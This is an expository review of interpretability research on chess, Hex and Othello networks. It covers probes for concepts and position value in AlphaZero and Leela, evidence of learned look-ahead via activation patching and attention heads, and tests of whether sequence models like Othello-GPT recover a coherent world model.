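The $R^2$ for Stockfish's total score was very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after the network's tenth block, and it levelled off at about 128,000 of the million steps. A second training run gave very similar results for the concepts overall.

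In well-trained networks, the probes for threats, piece-count difference and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) did best in early blocks and much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in later computation and then discards them or encodes them nonlinearly. If so, they could be inputs to its evaluation. But probes could also do worse in later blocks for a quantity that the network never used.

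The penalty also affects what the scores mean. Probes could predict each side's piece count from every block and even from the raw input, but could predict the difference between the two counts only after training. The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a linear probe without the penalty could have computed it from the input. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later blocks encode the difference more compactly. A rising score may therefore mean that a concept has become easier to read from a few activations, and the raw-input baseline is lower than for an unrestricted linear probe.

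### How the concepts relate to the value output

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value output from the concepts, using

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b),$$

where $c$ is now a list of concept scores for the position. With only the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as inputs, the weights came close to the conventional piece values by 128,000 steps. With six of Stockfish's terms instead, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Space received a small weight late in training, and imbalance a slightly negative one.

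Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached similar conclusions by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw the other quantitative results. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely compared with the one from 32,000, and that the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 was in king safety.

This is reasonable evidence about the order in which AlphaZero's evaluations came to reflect these concepts, but it reveals little about the computation inside the network. The regression uses concept values calculated from the board and doesn't use the activations. Its weights are also hard to interpret individually, because when two concepts are correlated, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the fit. The negative weight for imbalance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero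 penalises a pair of bishops.

### When a value probe reads material

Correlated concepts cause a similar problem for probes on activations. Suppose a position's value is the sum of the player's advantage in material and in piece activity, and that these four positions are equally common:

| Material | Activity | Value | Best prediction from material |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
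| −3 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 |

If a network encodes material but not activity, a value probe can do no better than the last column. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared values add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40, and their average is zero, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4}{40} = 0.9.$$

The probe seems to have found position value in a network that only counts pieces. Testing it on new positions of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because material predicts value there too. In positions with equal material, though, the probe would predict 0 whether the value was +1 or −1, and $R^2$ would fall to 0.

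Stockfish's total is especially prone to this problem. Sandmann and colleagues, who also use Stockfish 8's terms, note that material dominates the total and plot a version without it. So material could account for much of the 0.75 that McGrath and colleagues found. To find out how much, one could train a probe on the total without material, or compare the original probe's score with that of a prediction from material alone.

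The probe's errors suggest that it picked up more than the current piece count. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's errors in the tenth block were largest. In all 12 where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The difference was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens, when White was a queen down, so a probe that only counted pieces would also have given White a low score. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore the coming recapture because its search handles exchanges separately. AlphaZero's activations apparently carry information about the recapture, although this may still be a form of material counting, one move ahead.

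Another way to separate material from value is to change the position. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which removing the pawn on b2 gives Black a material advantage. Leela's estimate nevertheless moves towards a draw, with a draw probability of 77.7%, because an idea for trapping a piece no longer works. This is a single position chosen to illustrate the network's style, but a large set of paired original and altered positions would make a good test for a value probe.

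McGrath and colleagues write that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, and that testing on held-out positions shows only that the confounder carries over to new games. They also explain why intervening on a single concept is difficult. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so changing "the queen can be captured" also changes "the king is in check". Editing the activations avoids this, but may push the network into states that never occur in play.

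### Concepts that a network encodes but does not act on

If a concept contributes to a network's evaluation, it should also affect how the network plays. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play for an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One simple pattern, the bridge, consists of two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

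For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a baseline, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. They also built 100 boards per pattern to test how the program plays. On boards with a bridge, for example, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other.

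By the end of training, the probes could detect most of the patterns well above the baseline, and the program could use all the helpful ones to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played in them in 25% of the tests. Probes also detected these patterns less well than others, so the moves aren't clear evidence that the network encodes the concept but doesn't use it. They also don't prove that the network lacks the concept, since training rewards only the result, and a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already won or lost.

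Lovering and colleagues also found the reverse, with play improving before probe accuracy did. This is probably because the program's tree search finds the right moves by calculation before the network learns to imitate them. A probe on the network can't detect a concept that exists only in the search. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board leads to a mistake there, so the link between probe accuracy and quality of play remains a correlation.

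Jiao and colleagues found a much sharper separation in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players. It receives the board and both players' ratings, so the researchers could change only the rating. They chose over a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Among those used for testing, its top choice was the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Yet linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating.

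The architecture makes this stability less surprising. A convolutional encoder first processes the board in the same way for every rating. Ratings enter the network only afterwards, in its two transformer blocks, and the residual stream carries the encoder's output forward. All 172 concepts are also fixed functions of the board. A probe that computed threats from the encoded piece positions would do equally well at every rating, even if the network itself never computed the threats.

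In a more informative second experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, on positions where that concept mattered. This raised the rate of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, the rate still reached 80.0%. The low-rating activations must therefore contain most of what a linear layer needs to find these moves. But a layer trained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions where other concepts mattered. It may have learned to always respond to one kind of threat, which works well on positions selected because that response is right.

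In Leela, the value and move outputs can disagree. In 97.0% of the puzzles that the network gets wrong, the value head gives a higher value to the position after the right move than to the one after the network's own choice. But the value output clearly reflects the win only after the right move has been made, so this doesn't mean that the network detects the win before moving.

To investigate why the network rejects these moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer favours. For a Stockfish concept $c$ and the move probabilities $\pi_\ell$ decoded from layer $\ell$, they calculated

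$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s \to m) - c(s)\bigr],$$

the average change in the concept if one picks a move with those probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then pushed the activations in the direction that most reduces the preference for countering threats. In one late layer, this raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger increase than random directions produced. With the same push, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles it had got wrong. This result is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the mistakes. However, the directions came from calculating how activations affect the chosen moves, so the experiment doesn't show that the network stores a quantity corresponding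 to Stockfish's threat score.

### Value in recent transformers

Few recent studies probe transformers for value itself. The closest is Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which breaks down the computation of a newer Leela network into sparse features without using labels. In layer 14, near the output, one feature responds to positions that the network considers very good for the player to move, and another to very bad ones. Lin and colleagues checked them against the network's own predicted value:

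| Feature | Predicted value | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls on such positions, and recall is the share of such positions where the feature is active. Finding these features without labels is stronger evidence than a trained probe that value is one of the network's own units. But this check still measures only correlation, and in a layer so close to the value head it gives little evidence of how the network arrived at its evaluation.

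In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a transformer with 270 million parameters for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and well-placed knights, that might contribute to an evaluation. The model was trained on Stockfish's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without search. The linear probes were roughly 70–85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell when probes trained on standard chess were tested on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

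Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. A plainer explanation, which McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero, is that later layers no longer need these quantities in linear form. The probes may also have had too little data, with at most 1,500 labelled positions of standard chess and 1,024 activations per token. A neural probe that read all the tokens together scored well below the linear ones on every concept in standard chess, which suggests overfitting. Since none of the probes targeted value, we can't tell from the study whether the network's evaluation depended on the six concepts.

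General-purpose language models have no value head and aren't trained specifically for chess, so finding position value in their middle layers would be more surprising. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling a language model's output distribution to its internal state* (2026) applied linear chess probes to Qwen and Mistral models without further training the models. The probes worked on both, though much less well on Mistral, and the study concludes that such models learn a representation of chess. It also recorded Stockfish's centipawn score for the same positions. Those scores could serve as targets for a value probe on the same activations, with a prediction from material alone as the baseline.

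## Do chess networks encode future moves?

A network can judge that a position is good without representing any particular continuation. A person who sacrifices a knight usually has a continuation in mind, because this makes sense only if the next move wins something back. The best evidence that a network represents future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero. The complete engine searches through continuations, but researchers have studied its policy network alone. This network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass, so any lookahead has to happen inside its layers.

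### One vector for each square

The version that most of them have analysed has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Othello-GPT has a vector for each move played so far, whereas Leela has one for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. To score a move, the network uses the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on:

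$$z_{s \to t} = q(x_s) \cdot k(x_t),$$

where $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the vectors of the source and target squares, and $q$ and $k$ are small networks with learned weights. The score for a rook move from d4 to h4 depends on the final vectors of d4 and h4 and on nothing else. Whatever the network has worked out about that move must reach one of those squares by the last layer, so researchers know where to start looking.

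In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue that this design makes both activations and attention patterns easy to attribute to squares, though they call their interpretability results preliminary. The earlier layers don't have to keep information about a square on that square, but layers seem to do so increasingly with depth. Lin and colleagues measured where the features that influence the chosen move are active in BT4, a newer Leela network. The share of that influence coming from features on the move's source and target squares rose through the layers and was close to 100% by the last.

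### Choosing positions that need calculation

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so h4 is the target square of the third move.

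They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it passed these tests:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50% when it receives the position in which the move is due.
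- The small network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty. Each test is reasonable, since Leela might solve easy puzzles by rules of thumb, and if it fails a puzzle, nobody knows which line to look for inside it. But the results cover only hard tactical positions that Leela solves and where the reply is nearly forced, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

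The filtering also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. Most effects were much weaker in the other 17%.

### Patching the square of a later move

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching to test which squares matter. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on an altered copy, then replaced one square's vector in one layer of the first run with the same square's vector from the second. If this lowers the probability of the winning move, the original vector carried information the network was using to choose that move.

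The altered copies have to be chosen carefully, because a large change would disturb everything at once. The researchers tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a pawn would block the h-file in front of the rook on h4. This matters only to a player who has thought of the rook move.

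The effect of each patch is the fall in the winning move's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect because the inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the first move's target square had the largest effect because the output reads the move's score from it. In the middle layers, the third move's target square also had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take the same move from 50% to about 37%.

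So the output depends on information stored on h4, a square the knight never touches. The experiment doesn't show what that information is. It could be "a rook on h4 gives mate", or something vaguer, such as "h4 is a good square for White". The squares of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply is obvious, or because hiding the best defence from the network would not make the first move look any worse.

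### Heads that connect the moves

If h4 matters for the decision to play the knight to g6, some component must carry information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that lets information move from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

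They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the winning move's log odds by over 1.5, enough to take its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. The third move's target also stops mattering at about the layer where this head acts, which fits this result. However, in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights matter more than this one. L12H12 is therefore one route for a common kind of combination, in which the reply lands on the same square as the first move.

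Other heads seem to carry information about what the third move would achieve. The researchers inspected the attention patterns of 360 heads and found 22 that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move takes a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information from the third move's target square to any square except the piece's starting square. They made that exception to keep the move itself visible. They used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, in which the third move still has consequences to work out.

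The winning move's log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. General damage does not easily explain this difference, since all three edits remove the same kind of connection.

These experiments partly identify the components that pass the result on, which is the most demanding of the claims set out at the start. They are far from a full account of the mechanism. Jenner and colleagues don't know how the network finds the third move, and they say they have no precise description of the algorithm. Leela also adds a term computed from the whole board to its attention scores, which makes it hard to trace why a head attends where it does.

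### The probe for the third move

The probe imitates L12H12. It takes the first move's target square $t_1$ as given and scores every square $y$ as a possible target $t_3$ for the third move:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(x_y^{\top} U^{\top} V x_{t_1}\right),$$

leaving out a bias term. $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce each square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, so the probe has about 49,000 weights. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from. Because these probes multiply the activations of two squares together, they can do slightly more than a linear probe.

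Jenner and colleagues trained them on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. (The abstract gives 92% for predicting the move, while the detailed results give it for the target square alone.) With the random network as the floor, the probe recovers

$$U_{\text{headroom}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.91$$

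of the headroom. This is good evidence that the third move is decodable and that the layers did most of the work of making it so. By itself it would not show that Leela uses the third move, but the patching experiments had already shown that its target square matters.

A stricter baseline would be a classifier that receives the board and a few chess features, such as the squares from which each piece could give check after the first move. The third move of a puzzle is often a check, so such a classifier might do far better than 15%. The small network's results are some evidence against this, since it assigns the third move a probability of at most 10% even when given the correct position. But the researchers chose the puzzles so that the small network would fail, and unlike the probe, it wasn't trained on puzzles of this kind.

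### Further ahead, and along two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so its label is 112. The sets differ sharply in which heads matter:

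| Set | Where the moves land | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Reply captures on the first square, third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | Third move captures where the reply landed | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In some longer lines without mate, another head, L12H17, seemed to do similar work.

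Probe accuracy fell with each further move. It was low for the seventh move, though still above the score on a random network, and Cruz describes this move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in some sets and almost none in others, so "up to seven moves ahead" is accurate only as an upper limit. The same arrangements of squares predicted a strong or weak effect wherever they occurred in a line, which suggests that the network reuses one procedure for later moves instead of learning a separate one for each distance.

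BT4 can solve puzzles that run beyond this range. Lin and colleagues report that, without search, it solved 97.0% of mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, which last nine moves by the same count. Either it looks further ahead than the older network, or it solves many long puzzles without representing the whole line.

Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line at a time, which they distinguish from search, which compares several. Cruz looked for signs of comparison in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one starting line A and the other line B. Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, as expected, because the two compete for probability. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect, which is more informative. Information about where line B leads evidently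 supports B's first move, so disturbing it makes A's first move more likely.

Lin and colleagues compared the 100 BT4 features that most influence the top move with the 100 that most influence the second-ranked move. On average, only 7% of the features in either list appeared in both, so the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel. The architecture alone would produce some of this separation, because different moves usually involve different squares.

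### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

In a study first released in August 2025, Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to read a move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had analysed. Leela rescales its activations after each addition, so they removed what the later layers add but kept the rescaling. The decoded moves get stronger with depth, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 for the complete network.

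The improvement across layers is not steady within a puzzle. In the 8,648 failed puzzles mentioned earlier, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the complete network plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles with the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that they required the network to fail in this way on the first move. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so the failures are not rare. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate.

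An intermediate layer might hit on the right move for a poor reason. In this set, 77% of the winning moves are checks and 78% are captures, and the early layers tend to like checks and captures whether or not they work. But in 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move was still on top after the last attention step, just before the final MLP. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated all three of the look-ahead tests on these puzzles:

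- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles.
- Removing the single L12H12 weight again lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that weight reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, cutting its odds by a factor of about six. Even with the weight in place, the network chose a different move. Among puzzles where patching detected look-ahead and the second-last layer still had the right answer, the winning move was no longer the network's top choice in 29.9% of cases after the weight was removed. In the rest, the winning move's lead may have depended on other heads or on the network's general tendency to favor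 checks.

A mechanism can therefore be real, active and correct without determining the output. Causal tests measure whether a component raises or lowers a move's probability, but other components may have a larger opposite effect. Anyone who treated the probe's output as Leela's plan would mispredict Leela's next move in all of these puzzles, including the large majority in which the probe correctly identifies the third move of the winning line.

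Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to learned priors, which are general preferences that work well in most positions. The network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the puzzles, and 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. The steering experiment described earlier recovered most of these puzzles, which supports this explanation, but the researchers have not identified the components that implement the preference for safe moves.

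They also checked whether the training target itself favoured the safe move. Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that the engine's search visits most. On the puzzles, this search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-last layer was closer to this target than the final output was. So in most of these puzzles the last layer moves the output away from the target that training would have used, presumably because such positions are too rare to outweigh a preference for safe moves that usually helps.

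Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4. White can mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen, but the network gives that move only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher. Switching off one feature, which registers White's own pawn on g2, raised the mating move to 90.6%, even though the pawn has no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues trace the pawn's influence to defensive features that the network weights too heavily.

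### Look-ahead or familiar patterns?

Strong players recognise many combinations on sight and remember the follow-up as part of the pattern. Leela could have learned the knight sacrifice in the same way, as an arrangement of king, pawns, knight and rook that makes g6 a good move. It might then encode h4 because h4 is part of that arrangement. A probe could therefore read the third move from the network even though the network had never computed what the rook would do on h4.

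The patching results show that changing h4's vector does more harm than changing other squares' vectors, which we wouldn't expect if h4 were only correlated with the right answer. Changing it also made the knight move less likely on average. This is evidence against another explanation, that h4 stands out as the target of a tempting immediate move in puzzles where the piece can already get there. Moves compete for probability, so disturbing a rival move should tend to make the knight move more likely. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines also fit the view that the network encodes future moves, since each line's third move seems to support that line's first move and not the other's.

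A subtler version, in which the network stores the whole combination together with its follow-up, is much harder to rule out. The piece-specific heads are some evidence against it, because information about h4 matters when it travels along rook moves before any rook has reached h4, as we'd expect if the network were working out what a rook would do there. The altered boards also count against it. Jenner and colleagues could almost always find a change to a single pawn or piece that ruined the winning move in Leela's evaluation but barely changed the small network's output, so any stored patterns must be quite detailed. However, the effects depend heavily on the type of combination, with separate heads for mates and for recaptures on one square, which looks more like a set of specialised routines than a general method. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from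 sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela looks ahead in many of the selected puzzles, if look-ahead means representing a later move and using it to choose the present one. Recalling a memorised combination and its follow-up would also meet this definition, and it is still unknown whether the network calculates the follow-up afresh. Cruz suggests testing this on chess with slightly different rules, where memorised combinations would often be wrong. A network that calculates might adapt if the rule change were part of its input, but Leela's input cannot represent one, and its rook heads learned how rooks move from ordinary chess. A more practical test would keep the rules and use new positions in which a familiar sacrifice fails only because of a distant piece, chosen without reference to Leela's own responses.

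## Can a network pass the probes and still get the game wrong?

A board probe's accuracy is an average over positions from ordinary games. A network with high probe accuracy could still predict different moves after two games that reached the same board, or fail to track the board in games unlike those in its training data. Researchers check for this by comparing the network's predictions after carefully chosen move sequences.

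### Two move orders, one board

In Othello, black can open with C5, white can reply C6, and black can continue with D6. Black can also play D6 first and C5 third. Both orders lead to the same board, with white to play and only two legal moves, marked with asterisks:

```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
A   . . . . . . . .
B   . . . . . . . .
C   . . . * B W . .
D   . . . B B B . .
E   . . . W B * . .
F   . . . . . . . .
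G   . . . . . . . .
H   . . . . . . . .
```

From here on, the rules treat the two games identically. But a network that receives only the moves gets a different input for each game, and a transformer's design doesn't guarantee that it will continue both the same way.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests around this requirement. They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. In Othello, the state is the board together with the player to move. Let $L(q)$ be the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, of any length, and let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that network $m$ accepts after the moves $s$. The network has recovered the game if

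$$L_m(s) = L(q)$$

for every state $q$ and every list of moves $s$ that leads to it.

A network that always identified exactly the right set of legal next moves would meet this condition. But a network can predict a legal move nearly every time and still be very far from meeting it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect 4 variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, predicts only legal moves until a column fills up. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

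Othello has a milder form of this problem. The openings C5 and D6 produce different boards, but white's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 in both cases, so we can't tell from the next move alone whether a network distinguishes them. We can tell from a two-move continuation, because C6 followed by D6 is legal after C5 but impossible after D6, where the square is already occupied. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, some continuation separates any two states that really differ, although it may have to be long.

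### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 1%. They then run two tests:

- **Sequence compression** uses two move lists that lead to the same state. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Sequence distinction** uses two move lists that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the differences between the network's accepted continuations that are real differences under the rules. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces.

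They applied these tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games treats identical boards almost identically. The boards in the compression test came from 1,000 random games, and each had to occur in at least two of them. Random games rarely reach the same board after the opening, so the test mostly used early boards, but the continuations ran to the end of the game. The result fits Cao and colleagues' conclusion that Othello-GPT follows the rules "to a large extent".

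The championship network's compression score of 0.00 is harder to interpret. For each pair of move lists, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one list. The pair failed if the network gave any move in those continuations a probability below 1% after the other list. With about 50 moves left in the game, that is about 1,500 checks per pair. If each check had an independent 1% chance of failing, a pair would pass about three times in ten million. So a score of zero shows that the network's predictions depend on move order, but possibly only slightly.

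The 1% threshold also suits the network trained on random games better than the one trained on championship games. The first gives legal moves roughly equal probabilities, usually far above 1%, and illegal moves probabilities far below it. The second may give a legal move less than 1% just because no strong player would choose it. It might even be reasonable for its predictions to depend on move order, if the order carries information about who is playing. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.0001% for networks trained on taxi routes, one compression score rose from 0.10 to 0.70.

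### Replacing moves with other legal ones

Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a threshold. Each network played games by choosing its top move, but they replaced some of these moves with either a random legal move or the legal move the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

| Chance of replacing each move | Championship, random move | Championship, least likely move | Random games, random move | Random games, least likely move |
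|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

With a 1% chance of replacement per move, only about 45% of 60-move games contain a replaced move. Since 34% of the championship network's games failed when the replacements were random, the network made an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of the games with a replacement. This is much stronger evidence of incoherence than the compression score, because the network only had to find one legal move at a time.

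The perfect score without replacements is also misleading. On held-out championship games, this network's top move was illegal about three times in a 60-move game. Its own games were probably all legal because its top choices kept them on very common lines.

Vafa and colleagues point out that the earlier tests, including the board probe, make the two networks look similar, but the probe did indicate a difference. Li and colleagues' best probe got about six squares per board wrong for the championship network, compared with about one for the other. Still, few people would guess from the championship network's 90.6% accuracy that one unexpected move usually leads it to make an illegal one.

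One of the taxi-route networks shows more clearly that a network can pass a probe and still be incoherent. Vafa and colleagues trained it on random routes through Manhattan, given as lists of turns. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and nearly all of the network's top predictions were possible turns. Yet its compression score was only 0.50, because it often treated two routes to the same place differently. The score was perfect when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two such routes, so the disagreements appeared only further along the route.

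### Does a network generalise by board?

If a network has learned to think of Othello in terms of boards, it should be easy to teach it something new about boards. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the network itself:

1. Give every board in a collection a label of 0 or 1 at random.
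2. Train a copy of the network on 100 move lists, each labelled according to the board it leads to.
3. Have the copy label other move lists.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

Boards outside the training set have no single right label. But a network that generalises by board should give the same label to two move lists that reach the same board, and its labels for different boards should agree only by chance. The table shows how well each network meets these two standards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An "untrained" network starts this procedure with random weights, and a "trained" one has first learned to predict Othello moves. Every network except the transformer processes the moves in order and carries a running summary from one move to the next.

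| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it was no more consistent than an untrained transformer at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. The untrained transformer may have done fairly well by relying on which squares were occupied, since that is easy to get from the moves and differs between most boards.

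To see which boards the trained networks were grouping together, Vafa and colleagues then split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves, like the boards after C5 and D6, and those with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second, and the other four networks also scored lower on the first. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

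They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. That would make sense for networks trained to predict the next move, although a score of 0.458 means that the transformer still separates many boards with the same legal moves. The comparison is also probably confounded, because boards with the same legal moves are likely to have more discs in common than boards with different legal moves. A network that gave similar boards similar labels would therefore produce the same pattern. Matching the pairs by how many squares differ would help to rule this out.

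### Absent, or not drawn on?

These results seem to contradict the finding that linear probes can recover almost the whole board from Othello-GPT. The transformer here has 12 layers instead of Othello-GPT's 8, but it also trained on 20 million games and predicts legal moves about as well, so its activations probably contain the board too.

However, the two methods measure different things. A linear probe is trained to find the board, while fine-tuning on 100 random labels rewards the network for using any feature that distinguishes those 100 move lists, such as the latest move or the length of the list. The board could be fully encoded and still have little effect on the fine-tuning result, because nothing in the random labels makes it the most useful feature. Vafa and colleagues say they study how a model learns, rather than what its fixed representations encode.

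More data did not clearly help either. With 500 labelled examples, the transformer was better at telling different boards apart (0.853) but less consistent about identical ones (0.578). Vafa and colleagues also built the test from only 210 ten-move openings, all rearrangements of one another, so that a network could not succeed just by recognising the same moves in a different order. The test therefore does not measure how well the network handles later positions.

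The same study provides the best evidence that the board was available. The researchers trained the networks on three new tasks that depend on the colours of the discs. The table shows the transformer's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Without Othello training | With Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
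| Whether black has more discs on the edges | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Othello training improved accuracy for all five networks on all three tasks. It evidently gave them information about disc colours that further training could use when the task required it.

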